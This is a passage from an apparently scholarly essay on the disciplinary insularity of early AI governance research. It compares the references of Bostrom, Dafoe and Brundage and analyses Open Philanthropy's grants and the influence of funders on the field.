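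The *American Political Science Review* gave 4.1 percent of its citations to the leading economics journals, about five times the share that economists gave to political science. Fourcade and her colleagues also cite 1997 figures showing that 81 percent of citations in economics stayed within the discipline, compared with 59 percent in political science and 52 percent in sociology. In a survey they cite, about 57 percent of American economics professors disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with fewer than a third of professors in political science and in sociology.

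For philosophy, people tend to cite *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2018). In a sample of articles from elite English-language philosophy journals, 97 percent of citations were to work originally written in English. Of the journals' editorial board members, 96 percent worked in countries where most people speak English.

These numbers are impressive, but they measure the language of the works philosophers cite, not the discipline. They give no reason to expect that a philosopher will ignore Perrow or Shavell, who both wrote in English. They do suggest that AI governance research might overlook writing on technology in other languages, such as German or Chinese. GovAI's Jeffrey Ding helped with the Chinese part of that gap by publishing a report on China's AI plans in 2018 and, according to GovAI, running a weekly newsletter of translations from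 Chinese writers on AI policy.

The insularity that Fourcade and her colleagues measured in economics was already weakening by the time GovAI existed. *Inside Job or Deep Impact?* (2020), by Josh Angrist and colleagues, found that economists had become more likely to cite the other social sciences. It also found that other disciplines were citing economics clearly more often, largely because of empirical work. This second finding is good evidence that economists don't write only for each other, but it doesn't show that they read other fields, since a discipline can be widely cited while citing hardly anyone.

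Even where the habit is real, a journal's average is a weak guide to what one person does after they stop writing for it. Bostrom and Hanson spent most of this period writing things that no ordinary philosophy or economics journal would have published. They had no editor in their discipline to satisfy, so its conventions influenced them less, and we have to look at what they wrote.

### Three texts by authors with different training

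Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Dafoe's research agenda (2018) and Brundage's doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), are useful to compare. Each tries to survey much of the subject, and Bostrom, a philosopher, Dafoe, a political scientist, and Brundage, a scholar of science and technology studies, all worked at FHI. Brundage's committee at Arizona State University approved his dissertation in April 2018, but the final version is dated December 2019 and includes later material.

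| Neighboring field | *Superintelligence* | Dafoe's agenda | Brundage's dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | History of nuclear races and of the Baruch Plan | Four notes, and much of the discussion of how to end a race | Work on dual-use technology and on the balance of offense and defense |
| Safety engineering | Little or nothing | Perrow, and otherwise mostly studies of weapons | None of the standard works |
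| Science and technology studies | Little or nothing | Nothing | The framework of the whole text |
| Risk regulation | Little or nothing | An official report on a stock market crash, and a reading list on self-regulation | Technology assessment, and a European study of ignored early warnings |
| Law | Little or nothing | One article on compliance with arms control agreements | Several legal scholars, among them Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof |
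| AI ethics | Barely existed in 2014 | One paper on fairness, listed under AI safety | Work on bias, accountability and transparency |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* draws on a wide range of fields. He used economic history to argue that growth has sped up sharply before, and neuroscience and genetics to compare possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence. To think about wages in a world of cheap machine labor, he looked at American horses, whose numbers fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. He described controlling a powerful AI as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your goals rather than their own. He also compared how long rival states took to match each other's bombs and rockets, and recounted the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place nuclear technology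 under an international agency.

Bostrom discussed several ways of restraining a powerful machine, such as sealing it off from the world, limiting its abilities, or setting tripwires that shut it down. He reasoned about how each might fail mainly from first principles and from papers by colleagues at FHI and MIRI. He made little use of the decades of records that engineers in aviation and nuclear power had on how barriers and alarms fail in practice. Those records include many cases of people ignoring a warning or switching off a safeguard, which is how many of the failures he worried about would start. One can still defend his approach, because a reactor doesn't try to outwit its operators, as a powerful machine might.

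Another gap concerns Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds roughly that if research doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Scholars of science and technology have argued for decades about claims of this kind, which they call technological determinism and mostly reject. Bostrom didn't take up that debate. He said that even if the conjecture is true, it matters a great deal when a technology arrives, who has it, and what else exists by then, and that funding can influence all of this. Many critics of determinism would agree. He seems to have reached part of their position without going through their literature. This was faster, but it left out whatever they had learned about how attempts to steer technology turn out.

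### A political scientist's references

Counting co-written works, 14 of the 118 notes in Dafoe's agenda cite Bostrom and eight cite Yudkowsky. Six notes cover arms control or accidents. Notes are a crude unit, since some contain a passing remark and others half a dozen works, but the proportions give a fair idea of which literature the agenda refers readers to.

Dafoe took more from arms control than the notes on it show. He listed six conditions that make international cooperation on AI more likely, and at least two come directly from nuclear diplomacy. One is that outsiders can verify compliance quickly and publicly. Another is a long "breakout time", the period a state needs to get a dangerous capability after it stops complying. He then set out four kinds of international body, from an agency that only writes safety standards to one that controls the dangerous technology itself, and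 took his examples from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the plans of 1946. He cites no source for most of this, so a bibliometric study would miss it, even though it is the kind of borrowing critics wanted. Dafoe also told Wiblin and Harris that many in his group had read a lot about those early plans.

Dafoe, a political scientist, cited eight works on accidents, more than he cited on arms control, but six of the eight are about weapons. When he wrote that engineers put a lot of effort into keeping bridges up, car brakes working and hospital drugs correct, he cited Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* and Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, both about near-disasters with nuclear weapons. Sagan is also a political scientist. Dafoe didn't cite Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known academic writer on accidents in software-controlled systems. The agenda includes research on accidents,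 but nearly all of it came through security studies rather than safety engineering.

Dafoe also cited Perrow in the agenda, but he gave the theory of normal accidents only one sentence, illustrating it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares. He didn't ask what follows if Perrow is right. Perrow thought that adding safeguards to a tightly linked system can make it more complex and so more dangerous, and that society should abandon some technologies altogether. Either conclusion would matter a lot to a research program on making advanced AI safe.

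Dafoe also left out citations where neighboring fields had relevant research. Under the heading "Public Opinion and Regulation", he mentioned public resistance to genetically modified crops and nuclear energy, two of the most studied cases in risk regulation, but the only source there is an article about Sputnik from the CIA's in-house journal. He compared AI safety with the regulation of companies, discussing Enron, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions scandal without citing any sources. He mentioned lawsuits once, suggesting that they might improve companies' incentives after a few accidents. Shavell's point about judgment-proof firms would have been a natural objection.

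But the agenda is least developed, as Dafoe admitted, on how to design institutions, a subject from his own discipline of political science. He told readers to learn from political scientists and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance", but that section has no notes. His training doesn't explain the missing notes, since he knew exactly whom to cite. An unfinished draft seems a better explanation. He also warned readers at the start that the agenda covered topics beyond his expertise, and invited specialists to write short reviews of whatever it neglected.

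Even so, an agenda's omissions have consequences that an ordinary paper's don't. Dafoe wrote his agenda to introduce new researchers to the field, and he told them to follow the references if they wanted more. His lists of the expertise needed for each part of the work include neuroscience, economic modeling, the history of technology, psychology and religion, but not law, safety engineering or science and technology studies. A newcomer who followed this advice would have had no particular reason to read legal research.

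### The discipline that Dafoe left

Ignorance can't explain why the agenda leaves out science and technology studies, because Dafoe had been a graduate student in the subject. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had started a doctorate in it at Cornell because the name sounded broad enough to include AI and humanity. He found that the subject there meant a "social constructivist" approach, which stresses how people's choices and interests shape a technology and plays down any momentum the technology has of its own.

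Dafoe disagreed, and wrote his master's thesis on technological determinism. One of his cases was nineteenth-century Japan, where the Tokugawa regime tried to keep foreigners out and preserve the society it wanted until the arrival of Commodore Perry's American warships made that impossible. Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition limit a group's freedom to construct its own world. He then moved to political science, where competition between states is a central subject.

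Dafoe continued the argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He reviewed 60 references for it, the top 20 results from a Google Scholar search for the term in each of three leading journals of science and technology studies. One of the three, *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, published the article. Dotson (2015), writing in another journal in the field, cited Dafoe on how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable.

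Three years later, Dafoe's agenda cited neither his own article nor any of those 60 works, though the article's idea seems to reappear in it. One of the agenda's four extreme risks, the erosion of values under competition, is close to what he had concluded about Japan.

Dafoe may have chosen not to cite more of the field because he judged that it had little to offer on his question, and he was better placed than most to judge. Or he may have had his readers in mind, since he addressed the agenda to people who prioritize extreme risks, many of them effective altruists, and few of them would have recognized names from the field. Either way, the simple training explanation, that people don't cite what they never learned, fails for this author and this discipline.

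The comparison also supports a different explanation, that refereeing leads researchers to read more widely. The same person cited science and technology studies heavily in an article for a journal that specialists referee, but not at all in a report that his own institute published. The difference may also reflect subject matter, since the article was about a debate within the discipline and the report was not.

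### What Brundage brought, and what he found missing

Brundage built his dissertation on responsible research and innovation. By his account, the framework owes a lot to arguments about nanotechnology in the 2000s. American legislation on nanotechnology funded two centers to study the technology's effects on society, including one at Arizona State led by David Guston, who chaired Brundage's committee. Brundage finished the dissertation while working at FHI, and he thanks Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn for putting up with his divided attention.

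He used the framework to grade AI governance on four dimensions. He found anticipation underdeveloped. There were plenty of predictions about AI, but little agreement on methods and few attempts to turn different possible futures into decisions. Energy researchers did this much better. He also found too little reflexivity, the habit of questioning one's own assumptions. Researchers had interpreted inclusion narrowly and had hardly responded to the ethical concerns people raised.

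Brundage's example of inclusion shows what the framework could add in practice, since an author without this background might only have called for "public input." When NASA had to choose between options for dealing with asteroids, it helped arrange forums in which a representative sample of ordinary people learned the basics, worked through scenarios and questioned experts. The organizers made the experts' answers anonymous so that nobody would defer to a famous name. The White House workshops on AI in 2016 also aimed partly to engage the public, but Brundage, who attended two of them, thought they were much less carefully designed.

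He then tried methods that the framework recommends. In June 2017 he and Lauren Keeler, another member of his committee, ran a scenario workshop where participants picked two big uncertainties about AI, crossed them to get four possible futures, and sketched each one. He also surveyed experts and built simple models, including one to work out which standard game an AI "arms race" most resembles. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Building trust can therefore solve a stag hunt but not, by itself, a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

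Brundage saw "little connection" between the new efforts at AI governance and existing scholarly frameworks for governing science and technology. Elsewhere he wrote that research on responsible innovation and research on AI governance had gone on "mostly independently", and the exception he named was his own 2015 paper.

This testimony is valuable because Brundage knew both sides, but it isn't specifically about FHI. He used "AI governance" for almost everyone then working on AI and society, including researchers on algorithmic bias, the engineers' association IEEE, and national governments. If all of them lacked the connection, the philosophers at FHI can't have been the whole cause. Brundage was also a doctoral student, who needed a gap in existing research to fill and had good reason to describe it as wide. He revised the text until late 2019, so it's hard to say which year his diagnosis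 describes.

The neglect was mutual. Brundage complained that writers on responsible innovation had paid too little attention to what distinguishes general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, end up in almost every part of the economy. They tended to question claims that a technology would be this important, and they had done little work on how competition between developers affects the result. People at FHI assumed that AI would transform the world and that a race might make it unsafe, so this literature was weakest where they most wanted help. Brundage had posed three questions for AI researchers in 2015, about AI's effects, its uses and what the public wants from it, but he had to extend the literature by adding a fourth, about preventing misuse and getting developers to cooperate.

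He also had evidence that older disciplines had studied AI. The journal *AI & Society* had been publishing since 1987 and *Artificial Intelligence and Law* since 1992, and legal scholars had been debating robots at the We Robot conferences. Brundage judged that neither journal won a lasting place in discussions of AI governance, and guessed that too few people saw the subject as urgent at the time. This literature was available, but it might not have helped much with Dafoe's extreme scenarios.

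Brundage also overlooked relevant work, and his omissions reflect his training, as Dafoe's do. He cited legal scholars, historians of technology and critics of biased algorithms, most of whom are missing from Dafoe's agenda. But he did not cite Perrow or Leveson, and he gave only one sentence to control engineers' long experience with safety. Dafoe, the political scientist, was the only one of the three authors who used research on accidents, which he found in books about nuclear weapons.

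### Why one expert was not enough

By early 2018, Brundage, who worked at FHI, knew science and technology studies well, had applied it to AI, and had written that AI governance research was missing it. Dafoe thanked him for his help with the agenda, which came out four months after the committee approved Brundage's dissertation. The agenda cites Brundage for a report on malicious uses of AI but doesn't mention responsible innovation. Having a colleague who knew this literature clearly didn't lead others to cite it.

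This makes training a weaker explanation for the group as a whole, though not for individuals. Each of the three authors drew most easily on what he had studied, and nothing in these texts suggests that colleagues learned it from one another. If so, filling a gap takes enough people from a discipline to write together, comment on each other's drafts and train newcomers, and a group of five can't have that for six neighboring fields. Relying on one person for a field also leaves the group vulnerable to departures. Brundage left for OpenAI in 2018, and much of FHI's knowledge of responsible innovation presumably went with him.

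*Governing Boring Apocalypses*, also from 2018, shows how ideas from a neighboring field could enter AI governance research. Two legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen, Hin-Yan Liu and Kristian Cedervall Lauta, wrote it with Maas. They urged existential risk researchers to look beyond hazards to vulnerability and exposure, as disaster researchers already did. GovAI listed the paper among its main publications that year, even though it criticized the kind of work FHI was known for. Maas, who was training in law, also wrote the paper on normal accidents in AI that Dafoe cited alongside Perrow. In both cases, someone who already knew the new literature introduced it, and in the first case that person had outside co-authors.

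"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence," of which Brundage was a lead author, recommended looking for good practice in fields with more experience of dangerous knowledge, and named computer security in particular. By convention, security researchers who found a flaw told the software's maker privately, allowed time for a repair, and only then published. An AI laboratory could try something like this without reading any theory. Advocates of responsible innovation asked for more, since they wanted researchers to rethink whom they consulted and why they were building something at all.

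The wide reading in Brundage's dissertation may also owe as much to his examiners as to his education. Guston and Erik Fisher were established scholars of responsible innovation, and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, was openly skeptical of the fears in *Superintelligence*. A student who had ignored their literature would have had trouble passing. No such committee had to approve Bostrom's control methods or Dafoe's paragraph on corporate scandals. Comparing what Brundage cited for Arizona State with what he cited when he wrote for FHI, with no committee to satisfy, would help separate the effect of training from the effect of examiners.

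## Grant records and shared networks

Brundage had to satisfy an examining committee, but most of his colleagues at FHI had to satisfy only their funders. From 2017 on, the funder was often Open Philanthropy, which also supported many of the organizations around FHI. Critics suspect that so much money from one source narrowed what researchers in the field read.

A funder may choose people who already think as it does. The best test would compare the applicants it accepted with those it rejected, but Open Philanthropy's grants database covers only the grants it made, so one has to look at the recipients. A funder may also decide which questions people study. Its calls for proposals and stated reasons for grants would be evidence of that, especially if researchers took up a question only after money for it became available.

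Funding can affect research in ways the funder doesn't intend. Researchers may keep their criticism to themselves because they fear losing support, even if the funder has never punished a critic. Drafts showing that they removed a critical passage before publication would be strong evidence of this, but researchers rarely release drafts, so the remaining evidence is testimony. A generous grant can also free researchers from needing anyone else's approval. To check for this, one could look at who assessed the applications and whether grantees wrote less for refereed journals after receiving the money.

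### Thirty-seven grants

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post from late 2020, opens with an example from arms control. When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on its nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn said the resulting report, by Ash Carter and others, had an "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues. Nunn and Richard Lugar then created a program that helped former Soviet states dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy hoped to fund something as useful in AI, though it added that it was not proposing arms control for AI as an urgent priority. The funder clearly knew that at least one neighboring field had relevant experience.

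In a footnote to the post, Open Philanthropy listed all 37 grants it had made since 2015 at least partly for the sake of AI governance. It also guessed how much of each grant supported AI governance rather than the recipient's other work: over 90 percent for 22 grants, between 35 and 90 percent for four, and under 35 percent for 11.

| Recipients | Grants | Grants over 90 percent for AI governance |
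|---|---|---|
| FHI (6), Future of Life Institute (4), 80,000 Hours (3), AI Impacts (2) | 15 | 2 |
| Dafoe at Yale, Hanson at George Mason University | 2 | 2 |
| Established policy and academic bodies | 17 | 16 |
| OpenAI, the engineer Andrew Lohn, a scholarship program | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 37 | 22 |

The Future of Life Institute does research and outreach on catastrophic risks, and AI Impacts studies when advanced AI might arrive. FHI's six grants include one made to "Oxford University" in 2020, probably for FHI's junior researchers. Among the established institutions, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, received four grants and the Wilson Center three. Eight others received one each: CSET, the RAND Corporation, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), UCLA's law school, MIT,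 the World Economic Forum and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The remaining two grants went to consulting firms. CSET is a borderline case because it belonged to an old school of foreign service but was itself new, and Open Philanthropy had helped create it.

Counting Dafoe and Hanson, who were members of the existential risk network, the network and the established bodies received 17 grants each. Of the 22 grants that were almost entirely for AI governance, 16 went to established bodies. The funder therefore did not care only about like-minded recipients.

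Established bodies received five of the 18 grants made up to the end of 2018, and 12 of the 19 made in 2019 and 2020. The recipients became more varied over time, whereas one would expect them to become more alike if the funder's money narrowed the field. But most of the outside grants came too late to influence Dafoe's agenda or the habits of the people who learned the field from it.

The outside money was also uneven across disciplines, with most of it going to scholars of national security. One grant went to a law school. A few, including those for Lohn, paid for work on how to be confident that a machine learning system is safe, a question that safety engineers would recognize. None went to a center for science and technology studies or to a group best known for AI ethics. Dafoe's references have much the same gaps. He and his funder may have influenced each other, or both may have thought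 that great-power rivalry was the most important part of the problem.

### Counting dollars

Counting grants gives a $67,000 planning grant the same weight as $55 million for CSET. According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk*, the smaller grant went to CISAC to explore projects on AI accidents in the context of technological competition.

Most of the policy bodies received small sums. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $260,000 so that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, could finish a manuscript on technological risks, hold a workshop and give speeches. A renewal in 2018 added $400,352 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*), and CNAS received another $116,744 in October 2020 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*). The consulting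 firm WestExec had a larger contract, $540,000, to produce and distribute a report for defense policymakers (Open Philanthropy, *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*).

FHI received far more. According to Open Philanthropy's published figures, FHI's four general and training grants from 2017 to 2020 totaled $16.8 million, and 80,000 Hours, the careers organization, received $510,000 in 2018, $4.8 million in 2019 and $3.5 million in 2020. The table applies Open Philanthropy's estimates of how much of each grant was for AI governance.

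| Recipient | Grants | Total | Part for AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 1 | $55.0 million | over $49.5 million |
| CNAS, WestExec and CISAC | 5 | $1.4 million | over $1.2 million |
| GovAI | 1 | $0.45 million | over $0.4 million |
| FHI, other grants | 4 | $16.8 million | under $5.9 million |
| 80,000 Hours | 3 | $8.8 million | under $3.1 million |
| Future of Life Institute, 2018 only | 1 | $0.25 million | under $0.1 million |

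These 15 grants total $82.6 million, and CSET received two-thirds of it. CSET's share of the AI governance portion was at least four-fifths. The largest grant missing from the table is $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, of which between $10.5 million and $27 million would count as AI governance by the same estimates. With that grant included, CSET still received more than half of the AI governance funding, and the other 21 missing grants are too small to change that.

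The result is quite different without CSET. The other policy bodies in the table received $1.4 million in total, while the network's organizations received $26.2 million, including up to $9.5 million for AI governance. The actual amount for governance may be much lower, because "under 35 percent" could mean 30 percent or 3 percent. But the governance share of FHI's funding was probably not close to zero, because Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, described staff for FHI's Governance of AI program as one of the largest pieces of the 2018 award.

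Most of the money for AI governance went to one institution that was well established in a neighboring field, but the funder's other large grants went to its own community. 80,000 Hours alone received several times as much as CNAS, WestExec and CISAC combined. Its grants paid for career advice that brought people into the field from effective altruism, so the governance estimate probably understates their effect on who joined.

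### How much of the institutes' income came from one source

Open Philanthropy made eight grants to FHI, worth $20.4 million in total. More than half of this came from the 2018 award. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the award's ceiling as £13.4 million over three years, which was more than $17 million at the exchange rate of the time. The database lists $12.25 million, so FHI may not have received the full amount, or part of it may have been recorded elsewhere.

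Open Philanthropy's records to February 2025 list ten grants to GovAI totaling $13.0 million, but $9.9 million of that dates from 2023 or later. During the early period, GovAI's researchers were mostly on FHI's payroll, so their funding is mainly in the FHI figures.

These records don't show what percentage of either institute's income the grants made up, because a funder's database covers only its own payments, not an institute's total receipts. Calling Open Philanthropy the "dominant funder" is a reasonable guess for FHI after 2018, given the size of the award, but it is wrong for 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* with almost nothing from safety engineering or law in it. The earliest grant to FHI that Good Ventures mentions dates from September 2016, so Open Philanthropy's money was not what narrowed Bostrom's reading.

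According to CSET, Open Philanthropy was its main funder and brought its total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million at the start, $8 million in January 2021, and another $38.9 million that August, the amount listed in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* describes a separate $2 million grant for work on AI and cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy's grants total about 51 times that amount. Few research centers depend so heavily on one donor, yet CSET hired from the security world and published largely data-driven reports for policymakers. Relying on one funder evidently doesn't force an organization to draw only on that funder's community.

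CNAS, by contrast, had many funders. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a profile compiled from American tax filings, lists 32 grantmakers that gave CNAS a total of $12.2 million between 2019 and 2024. Good Ventures was the largest, with about $3.5 million, or 28 percent, followed by the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. The true share is probably a little higher, because Good Ventures' listed payments begin in 2023, so Open Philanthropy's 2020 grants must have reached CNAS through another entity. Even so, CNAS could have survived losing this donor, and its analysts had other foundations to please, while it's much less clear that FHI could have survived the same loss.

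Open Philanthropy sometimes tried to limit this kind of dependence. It reported that in 2017 it told 80,000 Hours to expect a grant no larger than the amount the organization raised from other donors that year. This limit gives an organization a reason to find other donors, but those donors may come from the same movement.

Who assessed the applications may matter as much as the amounts. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)* recounts that the Committee for Effective Altruism Support reviewed GovAI's 2020 proposal to bring in two senior researchers and a postdoc, and that the committee's combined judgments set the grant at $450,000. The same committee handled two FHI grants that year, one for its Research Scholars Programme and another for doctoral students. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* describes the doctoral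 grant. Unlike a research council's specialist reviewers, this committee had no particular reason to ask why a proposal on treaties overlooked existing research on them.

### How the funder chose its questions

Open Philanthropy aimed to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do this, it looked for intermediate goals that would make a good outcome more likely, but it often couldn't tell which ones would help. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2020 post that stricter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

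Under its method, that kind of doubt raised the estimated cost of a grant's benefits. A $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If the chance of doing nothing falls to 40 percent and the other 20 percent becomes a chance of 100 units of harm, the average drops to 20 units and the cost of each doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm.

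Many proposals in risk regulation would do badly on this test, because a rule that makes one company safer can push risky work to another. The test favors research on which goals are worth pursuing. It was sensible to want such research in a new field, but the people best prepared to do it already thought in the funder's terms. A funder can therefore end up with narrow research without being prejudiced against other disciplines.

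Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, gave a similar account in 2021. He had struggled to find enough good grants to make and named three bottlenecks, one of which was a shortage of people. He estimated that the world had a few thousand committed longtermists, only a few of whom had the right skills and interests. As a result, he said, the vast majority of the grantmaking had supported people who, as far as he knew, weren't sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it.

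That only partly answers the charge that the funder chose only like-minded people. The grant list supports the claim if one counts dollars, of which CSET received the largest share, or counts only the grants mainly for AI governance, but not if one counts all 37 grants. Muehlhauser also had to guess at recipients' views, and working for an established institution doesn't make someone an outsider. Zwetsloot came to CSET from GovAI, and Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy itself.

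Another bottleneck was that nobody knew which intermediate goals to pursue. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with other veterans of the field. They still disagreed about basic questions, such as whether faster progress in AI makes catastrophe more or less likely, and he thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier. This is evidence against the idea that the funder had imposed a common view. But they may still have shared a sense of which questions were worth asking, since these were long conversations among people who already knew each other.

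The remaining bottleneck explains more about what the field's researchers read. Muehlhauser found it hard to define research projects that would be useful to longtermists even when done by non-longtermists. Occasionally this was partly because some of the information was dangerous to spread. More often, he said, it was because researchers approach a question differently depending on why they want the answer.

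Suppose the funder wants to know whether inspectors could enforce a limit on training advanced AI, and asks a historian of nuclear inspections. The historian might reasonably study how often inspectors caught cheating and how treaties survived it. But if the funder fears that a single hidden project could gain an unbeatable lead, even an excellent report on those questions might not help, because one undetected violation could produce that lead even if the treaty survived.

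Few people knew both subjects well enough to write better instructions. It was easier to give the question to a longtermist, who would have to learn the history alone. The historian never heard of the question, so wrote nothing about it and looked uninterested. Over time the insiders' questions also came to rely on more shared assumptions, which made each new one harder to explain to an outsider. If this is roughly what happened, the field could become more insular while everyone involved sincerely wanted outside help. Muehlhauser seems to have wanted it, since he advised newcomers to read about how other dangerous industries avoid disasters.

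A funder could avoid this problem by letting outside scholars choose their own questions. But it would then have to pay for much work it couldn't use, which was hard for Open Philanthropy to justify because it wanted as much benefit per dollar as possible.

### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

At the end of 2021, two researchers from within the community, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, released a paper called "Democratising Risk". They argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method, and that what they called the techno-utopian approach dominated it. This approach combines longtermism with utilitarian ethics and transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people outgrow their biological limits. Few people hold all of these views, and Cremer and Kemp thought that such a small group should not decide for everyone which risks matter. They wanted a wider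 range of disciplines and values in the field, and more democratic decisions about risk.

Cremer and Kemp's account of publishing the paper caused at least as much discussion as its argument. They had shown drafts to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to disagree, and the released version was the 28th. Many reviewers were helpful, but others accused them of poor scholarship or bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They reported that senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticized central figures in effective altruism could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, but said they did not know whether this fear was warranted.

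William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, replied soon afterward, though he had only had time to skim the paper. He said it pained him that people had discouraged them from publishing and that they had had to worry about money. He offered to help fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, or of the practical conclusions people drew from either, and invited suggestions, which he promised to try to consider within about a month.

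MacAskill's offer is some evidence that leading figures didn't want to punish critics, but he made it in public after a public complaint, and he was not in charge of Open Philanthropy's grants. Better evidence is that Open Philanthropy later funded the study in which Jehn and colleagues called existential risk research partially isolated. But that is one case, and the researchers were already part of the field.

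The scholars' fear could have had an effect even if it was mistaken. Someone who believes a critical paper will lose them a grant has a reason not to write it. The funder would never learn about the unwritten paper, which also makes the effect hard to measure. The scholars who warned Cremer and Kemp are anonymous, nobody has published their side of the conversations, and Cremer and Kemp both had a personal stake in how people understood the hostility.

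Fear of offending a funder also seems a poor explanation for most of the missing references. Open Philanthropy had no reason to object to a citation of Perrow or Shavell, and its own post opened with a success in arms control. Researchers would have had the most reason for caution where a neighboring field's findings came with an attack on the assumptions of AI governance, as they often did in science and technology studies. Even then, they did not always avoid such criticism, since GovAI listed the critical "Governing Boring Apocalypses" among its main publications.

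### The people Dafoe thanked

A footnote at the start of Dafoe's agenda thanks 39 people (Owain Evans of FHI is listed twice). It gives only their names, but many are easy to identify. Four worked for Open Philanthropy or had recently done so: Holden Karnofsky (who ran it), Muehlhauser, Toner, and Daniel Dewey. A fifth, Catherine Olsson, joined later and, according to Open Philanthropy, investigated grants with Dewey. The footnote also thanks Jaan Tallinn, a donor who had helped set up CSER.

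Several others worked at AI laboratories: Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI, Jan Leike at DeepMind and Chris Olah at Google. Dafoe gave special thanks to 13 people, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Amodei and Leike. Most of the rest were colleagues or associates from FHI.

But the 39 also included Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager, all established scholars of international relations, and Danzig, whose work at CNAS was also funded by Open Philanthropy. They included no comparable specialist in safety engineering. Brundage worked in science and technology studies but was still completing his doctorate. The acknowledgments thus show the same pattern as the references and the grants, with good connections to security scholars and weak ones to most other neighboring fields.

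A list of thanks is weaker evidence than it looks. Dafoe thanked people for "comments, conversations, and related work", so a person could be on the list because Dafoe had read something they wrote. The footnote doesn't show who read the whole draft and who only mentioned an idea in passing, or who praised the work and who strongly disagreed with it. It also leaves out anyone who declined to help, so it would be the same if Dafoe had asked ten safety engineers for comments and none had answered.

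The presence of funders can also be explained by their expertise. The field was tiny in 2018, and some of the people who had thought longest about advanced AI worked as grantmakers. Muehlhauser had led MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy. Dewey had worked at FHI, as had Nick Beckstead, the grant investigator for FHI's large 2018 award. Dafoe would have had good reason to consult them even if they had not been funders.

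The same people moved between the organizations that gave money and those that received it, and they brought their ideas along, which makes it hard to separate the funder's influence from the network's. In his agenda, for example, Dafoe explained transformative AI by quoting a definition from a 2016 post by Karnofsky, about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 Open Philanthropy in turn referred readers to Dafoe for priorities that overlapped with its own. Researchers were now describing their subject partly through a concept that a funder had introduced to guide its grants. Dafoe may have adopted the concept because it was useful, and he was already interested in large historical transitions, but he did not get it from the literature of any neighboring field.

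A better test would compare these acknowledgments with those in a security scholar's work on emerging technology from the same year. If a typical author in that field also thanked mostly friends, colleagues and the occasional donor, the agenda's acknowledgments would look normal. Another test would be whether Dafoe cited the people he thanked more often than equally relevant people he didn't thank.

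### Money and citation in AI research at large

Nobody seems to have tested whether Open Philanthropy's grants changed what their recipients cited. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas, and two colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, along with about 1.8 million references, and identifies each paper's funders from the acknowledgments. Industry had funded about 10 percent of the papers, public or nonprofit bodies had funded 51 percent, and the rest reported no funding.

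Gnewuch and Ruas measured insularity by taking the share of references that industry-funded papers gave to other industry-funded papers and subtracting the average share across funding types. The difference was 2 percentage points. They conclude that industry-funded research is more insular than unfunded research, but they also report that publicly funded papers and unfunded papers favored their own groups by more than that. The groups are also hard to compare because their sizes differ so much. An extra 2 percentage points would be 20 percent more than expected if a tenth of all references went to industry-funded papers, but only 4 percent more if half did.

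Their figures on subject matter are more relevant to the complaint that AI governance research engaged little with neighboring fields. In industry-funded papers, 77 percent of references were to the ten fields they cited most, eight of which were parts of computer science. The figure was 75 percent for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72 percent for those with none. References in funded papers were therefore slightly less varied, whoever the funder was. This may have little to do with the money itself, because expensive research on language and images attracts funding and also has a large recent literature to cite. Funded papers also cited slightly newer work. References in industry-funded papers were 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 in unfunded papers.

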